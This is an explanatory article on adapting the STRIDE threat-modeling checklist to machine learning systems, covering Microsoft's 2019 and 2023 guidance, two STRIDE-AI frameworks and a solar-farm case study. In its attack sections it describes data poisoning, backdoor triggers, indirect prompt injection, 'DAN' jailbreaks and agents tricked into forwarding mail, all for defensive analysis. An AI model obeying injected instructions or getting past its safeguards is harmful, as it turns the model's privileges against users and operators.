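# Extending STRIDE to machine learning models, training data and inference components

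## What is STRIDE, and what must it cover in a machine learning system?

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of security threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Software engineers use it in threat modeling, which means working out what could go wrong with a system, and what to do about it, before an attack happens. Two Microsoft employees devised the list in 1999 with products such as Windows and Office in mind. A machine learning system gets its behavior from data as well as code, which gives attackers openings those products did not have. Since 2019, Microsoft and several groups of researchers have tried to fit the resulting attacks under the same six headings.

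### Six threats and six properties

Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, asked every Microsoft product team to go through the six threats during design, before looking for flaws in the finished code. The article ran in an internal journal, and people outside the company could not read it for over a decade. Adam Shostack writes in *20 Years of STRIDE* that the article mattered for its method. Shostack, who later took charge of threat modeling at Microsoft, had co-written a paper on smart cards around the same time that reported what two experts had concluded, but Kohnfelder and Garg were the first to give structure to the search for threats.

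They defined a threat as any event, malicious or not, that could harm the system's resources. A vulnerability is the flaw that makes the event possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit the flaw. For example, the possibility of a stranger reading a private file is a threat, and the missing permission check that would allow it is a vulnerability.

Each STRIDE threat violates a security property, which is something a secure system should guarantee. *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) lists each threat with the property it violates and includes examples from everyday software. It was written for Microsoft developers who knew little about security.

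| Threat | Property it violates | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | Pretending to be someone or something else | A false site poses as microsoft.com |
| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data or code | An intruder alters a program library on disk, or a packet crossing a network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action | A user sends an email and later denies it |
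| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to people with no right to see it | Somebody publishes a customer list on a web site |
| Denial of service | Availability | Denying or degrading service to users | One packet ties up a processor for seconds |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Gaining abilities without permission | A user with a limited account becomes an administrator |

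Shostack's chart lists "authentication" as the first property. Mauri and Damiani's *STRIDE-AI*, a 2021 adaptation of the method to machine learning, uses "authenticity" instead, which applies to a file or a model as well as a person. The definitions of the threats had already broadened by 2007. Kohnfelder and Garg wrote of spoofing a user's identity and tampering with data, while Shostack's examples of spoofing include a web site and a Windows system file, and his definition of tampering includes code.

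Kohnfelder and Garg's 1999 paper held that the Windows 95 family was not subject to elevation of privilege, because those systems ran everything in privileged mode and an attacker had no lower level to rise from. The paper also listed problems outside the six STRIDE categories, including rogue administrators and trusted products that send a user's data back to the vendor.

### From a diagram to a list of threats

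An analyst begins with a data-flow diagram, a drawing of the system made from four kinds of element. External entities are people and systems outside the designers' control. Processes are running code. Data stores hold data at rest, such as in files or databases. Data flows are arrows that show data moving between the other elements. Microsoft added a dotted line called a trust boundary to the standard symbols, to mark where data or control passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the example of the border between the public internet and a private network, where a system may need to check whatever crosses. According to Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, a typical diagram has between 10 and 150 elements.

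The analyst then asks which threats apply to each element. Microsoft's teams at first checked every component against the whole list, but found this haphazard. They later noticed that some threats make sense only for certain types of element, so they drew up a table matching threats to element types and called the method "STRIDE per element".

| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
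|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data store | – | Yes | Logs only | Yes | Yes | – |
| Data flow | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |

Microsoft's 2007 blog post *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?*, by the engineer Larry Osterman, explains the gaps. An external entity may be a person, whom an attacker can impersonate and who can deny having done something, but it makes little sense to speak of elevating a person's privilege as one would a program's. A data store holds data and runs at no privilege level, so elevation of privilege does not apply to it either. Logs are a special case because an attacker who deletes or floods a log can then deny what it would have shown.

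Shostack traces the method to an unpublished analysis of known vulnerabilities by two colleagues, Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard. It concentrates on the kind of flaw that Microsoft issues updates for. He does not claim that the table applies universally, and he accepts that other organizations might extend or replace it. Extending it to machine learning therefore fits its history, but the evidence behind the original table concerns ordinary software and does not apply to a training set or a model.

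In *Threat Modeling* (2006), Hernan, Lambert and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on a fictional company, Fabrikam, whose salespeople send accounting files to a central server for analysis. Their first diagram contained a database that nobody read from. Data that is stored but never read is a sign that something is missing from the diagram, so they added the reader of the reports. They also reduced everything on the salespeople's side of the trust boundary to external entities, because an attacker there doesn't have to use the company's software.

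Then they applied the table. Files on their way to the server are a data flow, so someone could alter them, read them or stop them from arriving, which would do the most harm on the last day of a quarter. The program that collects the files is a process, so all six threats apply. For example, an impostor could pose as the collection server, or a salesperson could overwrite old figures and deny having done so. By asking a stock question about data flows, whether anything guards against replayed messages, they found a threat they had missed in their discussion, that a salesperson competing for a trip to Hawaii could submit the same sales twice.

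STRIDE's categories overlap, which does little harm for ordinary software. For example, someone who deletes a computer from Fabrikam's list of sales systems prevents a salesperson from registering sales. Hernan and colleagues call this tampering, but say it could equally be denial of service and advise readers not to worry about terminology. However, Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* explains that each category has its own set of possible defenses, so an analyst who has classified a threat should know how to counter it. If it is unclear which category fits a new kind of attack on a machine learning model, the analyst may choose a defense that does not work.

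A completed table also does not prove that a design is secure. Hernan and colleagues concede that components that each resist a threat may still be open to it when combined, often because combining them breaks an assumption that one of them relied on. Microsoft's current guidance recommends STRIDE to novices, but calls thinking like an attacker the most important part of the work and warns that the checklist may miss design flaws that only such thinking will catch. Shostack had found in 2008 that advice to think like an attacker was meaningless to many engineers, and he suggested that security experts try thinking like a professional chef to see how it felt. Both the checklist's gaps and the difficulty of thinking like an attacker matter in machine learning, because the people who compiled the checklist were not looking for attacks on machine learning systems and many software engineers do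 not know them.

### What machine learning adds to the diagram

Microsoft's guidance now lists machine learning models and training data as examples of assets, the things in a system worth protecting. On a diagram, training data is a data store, and much of it arrives from across a trust boundary. Developers of large models collect text and images from many public sources, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy one of the listed domains and replace the content there.

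Labels identify what each training example shows. Mauri and Damiani point out that changing enough of them shifts a classifier's boundary between categories. Validation data, which developers use to evaluate a model during training, can be even more sensitive to tampering. Training often stops when errors on this data rise, so altering a single item may be enough to stop it too soon.

The training process reads the data and labels and produces the weights, the numbers that determine how the finished model responds. As a process, it is open to all six threats. For example, an attacker might alter its source code or an outside library it uses. When the weights are stored in a file, they are a data store, but nobody can check them by reading them. Many developers start from weights that another company trained. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which malicious behavior planted in such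 a model survived further training by its new owner.

After training, an inference service loads the weights, accepts inputs and returns outputs. It is a process whose users are external entities, and many attacks require only the ability to send it queries. Systems built on large language models often also include retrieved context and tools. Retrieved context is material the system looks up for a particular question and adds to the model's input, such as company documents or web pages. Tools are programs the model can call, for example to search the web or run code, and a language model that acts through tools is called an agent.

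The element table is somewhat harder to apply to retrieved context and tools. A language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, and Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this fact. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which text meant as data runs as a database command. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* likewise describes data and control paths as blurring. Osterman left elevation of privilege out of the row for data stores because stored data operates at no privilege level. That remains true of a document in a database, but a model may treat a sentence in the document as an instruction and carry it out with whatever privileges the model's process has. An analyst could miss this threat by examining the store without following the data flow into the process.

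### The attacks

Poisoning means corrupting training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Vassilev and colleagues also use the word for direct changes to the model's parameters. A backdoor is hidden behavior, planted in a model, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An image classifier with a backdoor might work normally until a picture contains a small white square, and then give the label the attacker chose.

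An evasion attack alters an input, but not the model, so that the deployed model gives a wrong answer, such as classifying an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign. NIST calls the altered input an adversarial example, while Microsoft's 2019 papers on machine learning threats use the term adversarial perturbation.

Several attacks extract information through queries. Model inversion reconstructs private training data, or features of it, from a model's outputs. Vassilev and colleagues classify it as a form of data reconstruction and note that it produces images resembling the training examples of a class but cannot directly recover the examples themselves. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data, which can be damaging by itself if, say, the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease. Model extraction, or model stealing, copies a model's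 behavior or parameters by querying it.

Resource exhaustion means making a model consume so much computation, time or money that the service degrades. NIST's closest term is the energy-latency attack, which increases a model's energy use and delays its answers. A short text can have a similar effect on a language model by telling it to do a long task before it replies.

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to break the rules its developer trained or instructed it to follow. Prompt injection is text that a model wrongly treats as instructions. It is direct when the user supplies the text, and it overlaps with jailbreaking because a user can inject instructions to jailbreak a model. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result. The attacker is then a third party, and the victim is often the user.

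A confused deputy, an older idea from computer security, is a program that holds real authority and is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. Kohnfelder and Garg described this problem without using the name, and classed it as elevation of privilege. In their example, a server carries out privileged operations for an unauthorized user because it uses its own permissions when it should use the requester's limited ones. An agent that forwards confidential mail because of instructions on a web page is in a similar position.

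Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's aim rather than by STRIDE's categories. The aim may be to disrupt a service, make the system produce wrong results or obtain private information. For generative models they add a fourth aim, bypassing the owner's restrictions on use. The same technique can serve more than one aim, and prompt injection appears under all four.

### One attack per letter

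A common way to extend STRIDE is to assign each letter a single machine learning attack. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) do this in *STRIDE-AI*, which is separate from Mauri and Damiani's framework of the same name. They argue that secure code does not guarantee a secure model, since the training data may be poisoned, so each of the six threats needs to be reinterpreted.

| STRIDE threat | The 2026 STRIDE-AI version | Reason for the match | Example |
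|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | Attackers imitate a trusted model service to harvest prompts | A service advertises free access to GPT-4 and records the private code that users enter |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | A loss of integrity permanently changes behavior | Triggers in the training data force wrong classifications |
| Repudiation | Provenance loss | Accountability depends on tracing outputs to their sources | With logging off, nobody can trace a harmful output to its cause |
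| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Models memorize training data, and queries can recover it | Repeated queries to a medical model reconstruct patient data |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Running a model costs far more than checking a request | "Sponge examples", inputs built to maximize energy use and delay |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | Getting past safety guardrails amounts to gaining privilege | "DAN" ("Do Anything Now") prompts draw out content that safety training forbids |

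Alignment bypass is their name for what a jailbreak achieves. To use the table, an analyst maps the flow of data from collection to inference and marks what Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz call "probabilistic trust boundaries", a term they do not define. The analyst then looks for the six threats at each boundary, draws trees showing how an attacker might carry out each one, and chooses defenses by risk score. In Microsoft's procedure, by contrast, the type of element determines which threats to consider. The 2026 STRIDE-AI, which its creators tested on one sandboxed chatbot, has no equivalent of Microsoft's element table.

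Most of the rows are disputed, and some familiar attacks have no row of their own. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz recommend a software toolkit for testing evasion, but evasion is not in any of the six rows. They list membership inference and model stealing as dangers to the model but leave both out of the table. They treat indirect prompt injection as a route to alignment bypass, which puts it under elevation of privilege.

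## How did Microsoft connect machine learning attacks to STRIDE?

In November 2019, twenty years after Kohnfelder and Garg's article, Microsoft published three linked documents about attacks on machine learning systems. Under the heading "traditional parallels", it compared each attack with a security problem that engineers already knew, and it usually rated the attack's severity. Some of the parallels are STRIDE categories and others are not. Microsoft did not assign the attacks themselves to STRIDE's six categories, unlike Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, who did so in 2026.

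### The three documents of 2019

The work began with a taxonomy in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019). Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues counted more than 200 papers from the previous two years on attacks against machine learning, too many for engineers or lawyers to keep up with. They grouped the attacks into 11 intentional failures, which an attacker causes, and added 6 unintentional ones, in which a system does something unsafe without being attacked. For each attack they recorded how much the attacker must know, whether the attacker exceeds any permission, and whether the attack harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, which are three of the six properties behind STRIDE. The taxonomy leaves out authenticity and non-repudiation.

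Siva Kumar and colleagues discussed an early version with Microsoft teams, 23 outside partners, a standards organization and governments. After noticing that developers and lawyers often interpreted a machine learning failure as a traditional attack, such as data theft, they stressed the differences between the two.

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) is a guide for reviewing products that contain machine learning or depend on it. It supplements the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), the security practices that Microsoft's engineers follow when they build software. Security engineers and data scientists rarely have the same skills, and the guide is meant to help them discuss attacks without learning each other's jobs. It takes the 11 intentional failures, splits two of them into variants, and adds the parallels, severities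 and defenses.

The same team also wrote a bug bar, a table that rates the severity of each type of vulnerability so that staff know which reports to deal with first. *AI/ML pivots to the Security Development Lifecycle bug bar* has nine rows, all for malicious failures. It has no row for ordinary software flaws, which already had their own bug bar. Siva Kumar and colleagues said in 2019 that it rated each vulnerability, but the current version has no ratings and refers readers to a classification that Microsoft introduced in 2023. The threat-modeling document still lists the 2019 severities.

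### Parallels and severities

Microsoft's severity scale runs from Low through Moderate and Important to Critical. With the variants, Marshall and colleagues' eleven threats make fifteen entries.

| Threat | What the attacker does | Traditional parallel | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Perturbation: targeted misclassification | Crafts an input, often resembling noise, that the model puts in a class where it does not belong | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
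| 1b. Perturbation: source/target misclassification | Gets the model to give an input the label the attacker wants, such as "spam" for a harmless email | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
| 1c. Perturbation: random misclassification | Gets the model to give any label except the right one | Non-persistent denial of service | Important |
| 1d. Perturbation: confidence reduction | Lowers the model's confidence in right answers, or floods staff with false alarms | Non-persistent denial of service | Important |
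| 2a. Targeted data poisoning | Corrupts training data so that the model gets chosen examples wrong | A trojaned host that keeps the attacker on the network | Critical |
| 2b. Indiscriminate data poisoning | Ruins the quality of a whole dataset | Authenticated denial of service against a high-value asset | Important |
| 3. Model inversion | Recovers private features or training data through queries | Targeted, covert information disclosure | Important; Critical if the data is sensitive or personal |
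| 4. Membership inference | Finds out whether a record was in the training data | Data privacy | None, as a privacy issue |
| 5. Model stealing | Recreates the model through legitimate queries | "Read-only tampering" with system data; high-value information disclosure, with a question mark | Important for security-sensitive models; otherwise Moderate |
| 6. Neural net reprogramming | Turns the model to a task its creator did not intend | None: an abuse scenario | Important to Critical |
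| 7. Adversarial example in the physical domain | Shines colored light on a stop sign so that a self-driving car runs it | Elevation of privilege; remote code execution | Critical |
| 8. Malicious provider recovering training data | Supplies a backdoored algorithm that gives away the customer's private data | Targeted information disclosure | Important for personal data; otherwise Moderate |
| 9. Attack on the supply chain | Corrupts a shared model that others download and adapt | Compromise of a third-party non-security dependency; an app store unknowingly hosting malware | Critical |
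| 10. Backdoored model | Takes on the training for a customer and delivers a model that misclassifies chosen inputs | Compromise of a third-party security dependency, an update mechanism or a certificate authority | Critical |
| 11. Exploiting software dependencies | Uses an ordinary flaw, such as a buffer overflow, in the software around the model | Compromised open-source dependency; web server vulnerability | Variable, up to Critical |

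Nine of the fifteen entries name a STRIDE category, but none names spoofing or repudiation. Tampering appears once, for model stealing, where it fits badly because a thief who only sends queries modifies nothing. The question mark in that entry suggests that Marshall and colleagues were unsure of the match. They did not classify either kind of poisoning as tampering, although the 2026 STRIDE-AI treats poisoning as the standard case.

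Marshall and colleagues seem to have used the parallels mainly to set severities. They rate every entry that parallels elevation of privilege as Critical and every entry that parallels denial of service as Important. They explain their reasoning for model inversion, which the standard bug bar makes Important by default and which they raise to Critical if the attacker can extract sensitive or personal data.

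Some of Microsoft's classifications are odd. Making a classifier give any wrong answer counts as denial of service and is rated Important. Shining a light on a stop sign so that a car no longer recognizes it also requires only a wrong answer, but it counts as elevation of privilege and remote code execution (running one's own program on another person's machine) and is rated Critical. The obvious difference is that the car could hit someone, and the rating here reflects that harm much more than the category.

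The parallels don't help much in choosing defenses against perturbation. The usual defense against elevation of privilege is to check permissions, but that would not help much here because the attacker may be an ordinary user who is allowed to submit an image. Marshall and colleagues instead recommend training the model on adversarial examples, imposing a minimum time between queries, and "feature squeezing", which compares the model's output for an input with its output for a simplified copy. They acknowledge that perturbation does not necessarily end in elevation of privilege, but they chose the parallel because the attacker "is now in control of your model".

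The parallel with traditional security threats works better for model inversion. Microsoft recommends strong access control, a limit on queries, and answers that contain no more than the caller needs, all of which would also help protect an ordinary database from leaks.

In 2019, Microsoft had little to offer against two of the attacks on private data. Marshall and colleagues thought differential privacy would be effective against membership inference, because it limits how much any one record can influence a model's output, but they described the field as nascent at Microsoft. Against a malicious provider, they suggested homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, but said the company was investing little in it. They recommended research into how well both defenses worked in practice.

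Microsoft also cautioned against concentrating on the new attacks. It thought attackers could still break into the software beneath a model more easily than they could attack the learning itself, so a team that neglected ordinary security would make the machine learning attacks easier too.

### Questions for a security review

The list of threats is mainly for data scientists. It follows a set of questions, headed "Changing the way you view Trust Boundaries", for data scientists and security engineers to go through together. Marshall and colleagues advise readers to assume that an attacker has compromised both their training data and whoever provides it. They considered data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because engineers had no standard way to detect or counter it and many trained models on unvetted public datasets.

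In one of Microsoft's examples, a company collects data on oil futures from a well-known, trusted website. An attacker breaks into the website and can then change the data at will. Encrypting the connection and checking that the site is genuine would not protect the company, because the site itself is delivering the false data.

Many of the questions therefore concern what happens after bad data has arrived. They cover how the team would detect it, whether the team could trace a bad record to the moment it entered the dataset, and whether it could quarantine the record and retrain, or go back to an earlier version of the model. Other questions are about outputs, such as whether the model returns raw confidence scores, which an attacker could record and use to build a copy of the model. One question is how the reader would attack the sources of training data to harm a competitor, which makes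 the general advice to think like an attacker more specific.

Another group of questions covers harm to customers, online or in the physical world. For example, what would make the model return a result that led the service to lock out legitimate users? The last group covers suppliers and business partners. A partner with valid access to a face recognition service could build an application on top of it to make deepfakes, so Marshall and colleagues ask whether the team could revoke that access promptly.

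Shostack responded in January 2020 with *Threat Modeling Thursday*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He was glad that Microsoft was still investing in threat modeling, and he sympathized with how hard the task was. His main worry was that so many review questions implied a security advisor arriving shortly before release. He had long argued for starting early, and he showed how to put the questions in the future tense, asking how a team *will* know if someone poisons its data and whether it *will* train on what users supply. He added a question that makes sense only during design, about what the team will do each time it takes on a new data source.

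Shostack also thought that some of the questions were really instructions for drawing the diagram. For example, asking whether a team trains on user input is much the same as asking whether its data-flow diagram includes the training data. He was similarly puzzled by the "changed" view of trust boundaries. He read it as advice to consider where training data comes from and notice the trust boundaries there, and he could not see why that changed anything, since an analyst should already be tracking all the boundaries.

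A website that supplies training data is an external entity, and any competent diagram should include a line between it and the company. Marshall and colleagues also recommend planning for the failure of a source that has passed every check, which a diagram does not show. This advice has a precedent in Microsoft's general security principle of "assume breach," under which designers should expect attackers to get past the other layers of defense.

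Three of the eight questions about harm to customers concern trolling or bad publicity. Shostack attributed this focus to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had corrupted. He was surprised to find so little about bias, such as face recognition that works less well for some races.

Shostack did not expect analysts to find perturbation attacks through an ordinary STRIDE analysis unless they had special training. In his online courses, he was trying out treating the new attacks as subsets of the STRIDE categories. He left open whether this was better than creating a new model of attacks, as he thought Microsoft had done.

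### The 2023 severity classification

On August 8, 2023, the Microsoft Security Response Center announced three new categories for its bug bar in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. Inference manipulation means changing a model's response to particular requests without changing the model itself. It covers input perturbation and what Microsoft then called command injection, which is closely related to prompt injection. Model manipulation means interfering with training by altering the data or other components, such as the training code. Inferential information disclosure means using a model's responses to infer information about its training data, its weights or another user's input.

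Microsoft added the new categories alongside the old ones and separated them by how the attacker gets the result. Copying a model's weights from a badly configured storage account is information disclosure, as it would be for any other file, while reconstructing the model by querying it is inferential information disclosure. Altering stored weights is tampering, but altering the data before training is model manipulation. An attack that slows a model's responses remains denial of service. Microsoft thus kept the STRIDE names for ordinary attacks on machine learning components and, instead of looking for a parallel for every attack, created new names for those that work through the model's own learning or responses.

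Microsoft also set thresholds for what counts as a vulnerability. For a classifier, the researcher must show that a definite alteration to valid inputs consistently causes errors and has consequences for security, so finding one misclassified picture is not enough. Injecting text into a prompt counts only if the text substantially changes what the model does. A report is out of scope if only the attacker sees the manipulated response.

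In a later version, *Microsoft Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*, Microsoft uses the term prompt injection and rates it by the same rules as input perturbation. Either is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything. It is Important if the victim has to do something, such as click a link. The rating for attacks that infer information depends on how confidential the information is.

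| What the attacker infers | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A property of the whole dataset, such as the share of records in a sensitive class | Moderate | Low | Low |
| An unknown attribute of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A whole training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
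| The model's architecture or weights | Critical | Important | Low |
| Another user's input | Important | Low | Low |

Several of these ratings differ from those of 2019. Model stealing, formerly rated Important at most, can now be Critical. Membership inference, which Marshall and colleagues had left to the privacy staff, is now a security vulnerability, rated Moderate at most. Perturbation is no longer rated Critical just because the attacker chose which wrong label the model gives. In 2023, Microsoft listed the extraction of system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, as a type of vulnerability, but it no longer considers it one. Microsoft lists harmful content, such as hate speech or new information about chemical weapons, separately and without severities.

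The later version has no model manipulation category. On September 16, 2025, Microsoft removed the category from the awards in its *Copilot Bounty Program*, which pays outside researchers for finding vulnerabilities in its assistant. Microsoft said it did this to match the severity classification, but the program's revision history does not explain why the classification had changed. At the end of 2024, Microsoft offered up to $30,000 for a Critical vulnerability in any of the three AI categories. By 2026, it offered at most $8,000 in the two remaining categories, compared with $30,000 for an ordinary code injection flaw. These sums apply to one product, but they suggest that Microsoft had come to put a higher price on conventional flaws in an AI assistant than on most attacks through the model.

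### Two kinds of guidance since 2026

Microsoft continued to address poisoning after the category disappeared. On February 3, 2026, it extended the SDL to AI in *Microsoft SDL: Evolving security practices for an AI-powered world*, and argued that training data and model weights need as much protection as source code. In its example, an attacker poisons an identity-checking model to accept a picture of a raccoon with a monocle, so anyone with the picture can get in. In STRIDE's terms, this is tampering that makes spoofing possible, although Microsoft does not describe it that way.

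Microsoft argued that the extension was needed because AI systems collapse the clear trust boundaries of conventional software by mixing data, tools and agents on one platform. It also argued that traditional threat models do not account for prompt injection, data poisoning or malicious interactions with tools. It named six areas for new guidance: threat modeling, observability (seeing what a system is doing), protection of an AI system's memory, agent identity and permissions, model release, and safe shutdown.

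Microsoft also published advice on threat modeling in February 2026, in *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, which does not mention STRIDE. The 2019 document gave engineers a list of attacks, but Microsoft now tells them to start with assets, including users' safety, their trust in the system, and the integrity of prompts and of an agent's actions. The team then studies how the system really works, including how it assembles a prompt from instructions, memory and retrieved material, and where a human must approve an action. The team considers misuse, and accidents such as people relying on a wrong answer, only after these steps.

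Microsoft also recommends prioritizing threats by impact alone, rather than following the common practice of multiplying impact by likelihood. Something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global service. Microsoft instead uses likelihood to choose the response. A rare but severe failure may need a person to review each case, while a frequent one needs an automatic control.

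Some of this addresses Shostack's 2020 complaints. Microsoft now wants threat modeling done early and often, and it suggests starting by mapping where untrusted data enters the system, which is how Shostack had summarized the advice on trust boundaries. It also lists bias among the harms to consider.

Microsoft's general guidance still teaches the six STRIDE categories. Its training for software architects, *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling*, teaches them to apply STRIDE to each element of a diagram. *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* also explains STRIDE, and links to the 2019 document for machine learning. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* starts from assets and leaves out STRIDE, but it also links to the 2019 document, recommending it to teams whose generative AI applications handle sensitive data as a resource for keeping outside input separate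 from a system's instructions. However, Marshall and colleagues did not cover prompt injection. The closest attack on their list is neural net reprogramming, for which they found no traditional parallel.

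## How does STRIDE work when applied asset by asset?

STRIDE-AI, Mauri and Damiani's 2021 method, starts from a system's assets. An analyst lists what is worth protecting, works out how each item could fail, decides which security properties those failures would violate, and identifies the matching STRIDE threats. Microsoft's 2019 guidance, by contrast, starts from a list of attacks and does not define what integrity or availability means for a trained model. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) extended STRIDE-AI from data to models. It was written for security practitioners who have to deal with machine learning rather than for machine learning experts.

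Threat modelers had started from assets before. An older Microsoft guide to threat modeling lists "identify assets" as its first step, and Microsoft's 2026 advice on AI begins the same way. *AI Cybersecurity Challenges*, by the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA, 2020), had already sorted AI assets into six groups and looked for ways each could fail. Mauri and Damiani added definitions of the six STRIDE properties for machine learning, and tables that match assets to properties and threats.

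### How an asset can fail

The six groups are data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts. Artefacts are by-products of development, such as the design of the pipeline or the schemas that describe its data. Mauri and Damiani fill in tables for 18 assets from the data, models and artefacts groups. They leave actors, processes and tools to the reader, noting only that a training library needs integrity, authenticity and availability.

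Mauri and Damiani use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to find out how an asset can fail. This engineering method began in the military and spread to aerospace, nuclear electronics and cars. A failure mode is a way something can fail, and an effect is the waste or harm that follows. The asset's owners first list its functions. Other staff then note what each function depends on, including other assets, and look for defects that could impair it. Finally, security analysts match the failure modes to threats. Mauri and Damiani supply questions for each stage, such as what the asset must not do, how someone could misuse it, and what the end user would experience if it failed.

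Held-out test cases, for example, are inputs that a team keeps aside to check a model after deployment. They are meant to reveal when the model has become unreliable on especially important inputs, even if its overall accuracy is still good. They fail if accuracy on them no longer reflects what the business needs, which can lead the team to retrain a model that was working. An attacker could cause a similar failure by poisoning the test cases so that the model appears better or worse than it is.

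The analysis therefore finds accidents as well as attacks. Unclear requirements can lead to an inaccurate model, and a very large dataset can still represent the wrong population. The team can also score the severity of each failure. Mauri and Damiani suggest using this score as the minimum severity for any threat that could cause the failure.

### Six properties, redefined

Mauri and Damiani's 2021 paper gave each STRIDE property a definition specific to machine learning, and the 2022 paper kept all six.

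| Property | Threat that violates it | Definition in STRIDE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Spoofing | One can verify that the model generated the output it delivered |
| Integrity | Tampering | Unauthorized third parties cannot change or add to information that the model uses or generates during its life cycle |
| Non-repudiation | Repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model generated its output |
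| Confidentiality | Information disclosure | Using the model exposes nothing except its input and output |
| Availability | Denial of service | Given inputs, the model computes useful outputs that are clearly distinguishable from random noise |
| Authorization | Elevation of privilege | Only authorized parties can submit inputs and receive the corresponding outputs |

The definition of availability has changed the most. A server that answers every request promptly is available in the usual sense, but not under this definition if its answers are useless. The definition of integrity covers adding information as well as changing it. This matters because many poisoning attacks don't change the existing data. The definition of authorization is narrower. A customer who jailbreaks a chatbot may be entitled to submit inputs and receive outputs, so the jailbreak would not be a violation under this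 definition.

Some of the definitions are also hard to apply to data. The definition of authenticity concerns a model's output, but Mauri and Damiani require authenticity of labeled training data, which may not have come from a model. They seem to mean that the data came from its supposed source.

They explain only confidentiality at length. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier *F* on patient records *f*, and one record, *e*, belongs to a patient with an unusual diagnosis. It then trains a second model, *F′*, on the same records but with a random record *r* in place of *e*. The training set is confidential if someone who observes *F* can infer the same information about *e* as someone who observes *F′*, so including the patient's record should not help an observer learn about the patient.

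A nearest-neighbor classifier fails this test. It gives each new item the label of the most similar training item, so the training set is part of the deployed model. Anyone who submitted the patient's exact details would get that patient's diagnosis, whereas *F′* would return the diagnosis from some other record.

The test is very strict if taken literally, because most training records affect the model at least slightly. The 2021 paper cites Cynthia Dwork's work on differential privacy, which allows a small, measured difference between the two models. STRIDE-AI specifies no tolerance and no procedure for running the test, so it defines confidentiality without giving a team a way to check for it.

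### From properties to threats

Each property has a corresponding threat, so the properties an asset needs determine the threats it faces. For example, an asset that needs integrity and availability faces tampering and denial of service. Mauri and Damiani's tables list the properties and known attacks for each asset. These are the entries for data and models.

| Asset | Properties it needs | Attacks or failures listed |
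|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Availability | No direct attacks; legal liability from defective requirements |
| Raw data | Authenticity, confidentiality, availability, authorization | A company publishes biased data in the hope that competitors will train on it; input perturbation |
| Pre-processed data | Integrity, availability | An image changes its appearance when software rescales it |
| Labeled data | Authenticity, integrity | Random samples make the data useless; backdoors |
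| Augmented data (labeled data plus transformed or generated examples) | Integrity, availability | Malicious items inserted during augmentation, where they are hard to detect |
| Validation data | Integrity, availability | A small number of altered items cuts training short |
| Held-out test cases | Integrity, confidentiality, availability | Poisoned cases give a misleading accuracy figure |
| Inferences (the model's outputs) | Authenticity, integrity, availability, authorization | Eavesdropping |
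| Pre-processing algorithms | Integrity, availability | An attacker compromises the program or removes information it needs |
| Hyperparameters (settings that control training) | Confidentiality, availability, authorization | Theft of the settings |
| Learning algorithms | Integrity, confidentiality, availability | Adversarial examples; leaks from a poorly chosen algorithm |
| Model parameters | Confidentiality, availability, authorization | Model extraction |
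| Trained model | Integrity, availability | An attacker replaces the model file with a poisoned one |
| Deployed model | All six | Model inversion, evasion, membership inference and others |

The four artefacts get shorter lists. For example, a hardware design needs only confidentiality, because an attacker who measures a chip as it runs may be able to estimate the parameters of the model inside.

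### A solar farm's training data

Mauri and Damiani demonstrated the method on a system for Lightsource, a large European renewable energy company. The system predicts hardware failures at solar farms so staff can repair equipment before it breaks. The model runs on a separate platform belonging to TOREADOR, an EU-funded research project.

Sensors at a power station send their readings to a data logger, a card that signs them. The readings go to Lightsource's own computers, which pass them on to TOREADOR. TOREADOR uses them either to train the model or to make a prediction. Predictions return to Lightsource, where employees view them on a dashboard and decide what needs maintenance.

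One asset is the stream of training data from Lightsource to TOREADOR. It counts as labeled data, for which the table lists two security properties, authenticity and integrity. The threats that violate them are spoofing and tampering, respectively. The analyst then draws a tree for each threat to show the conditions under which it could happen.

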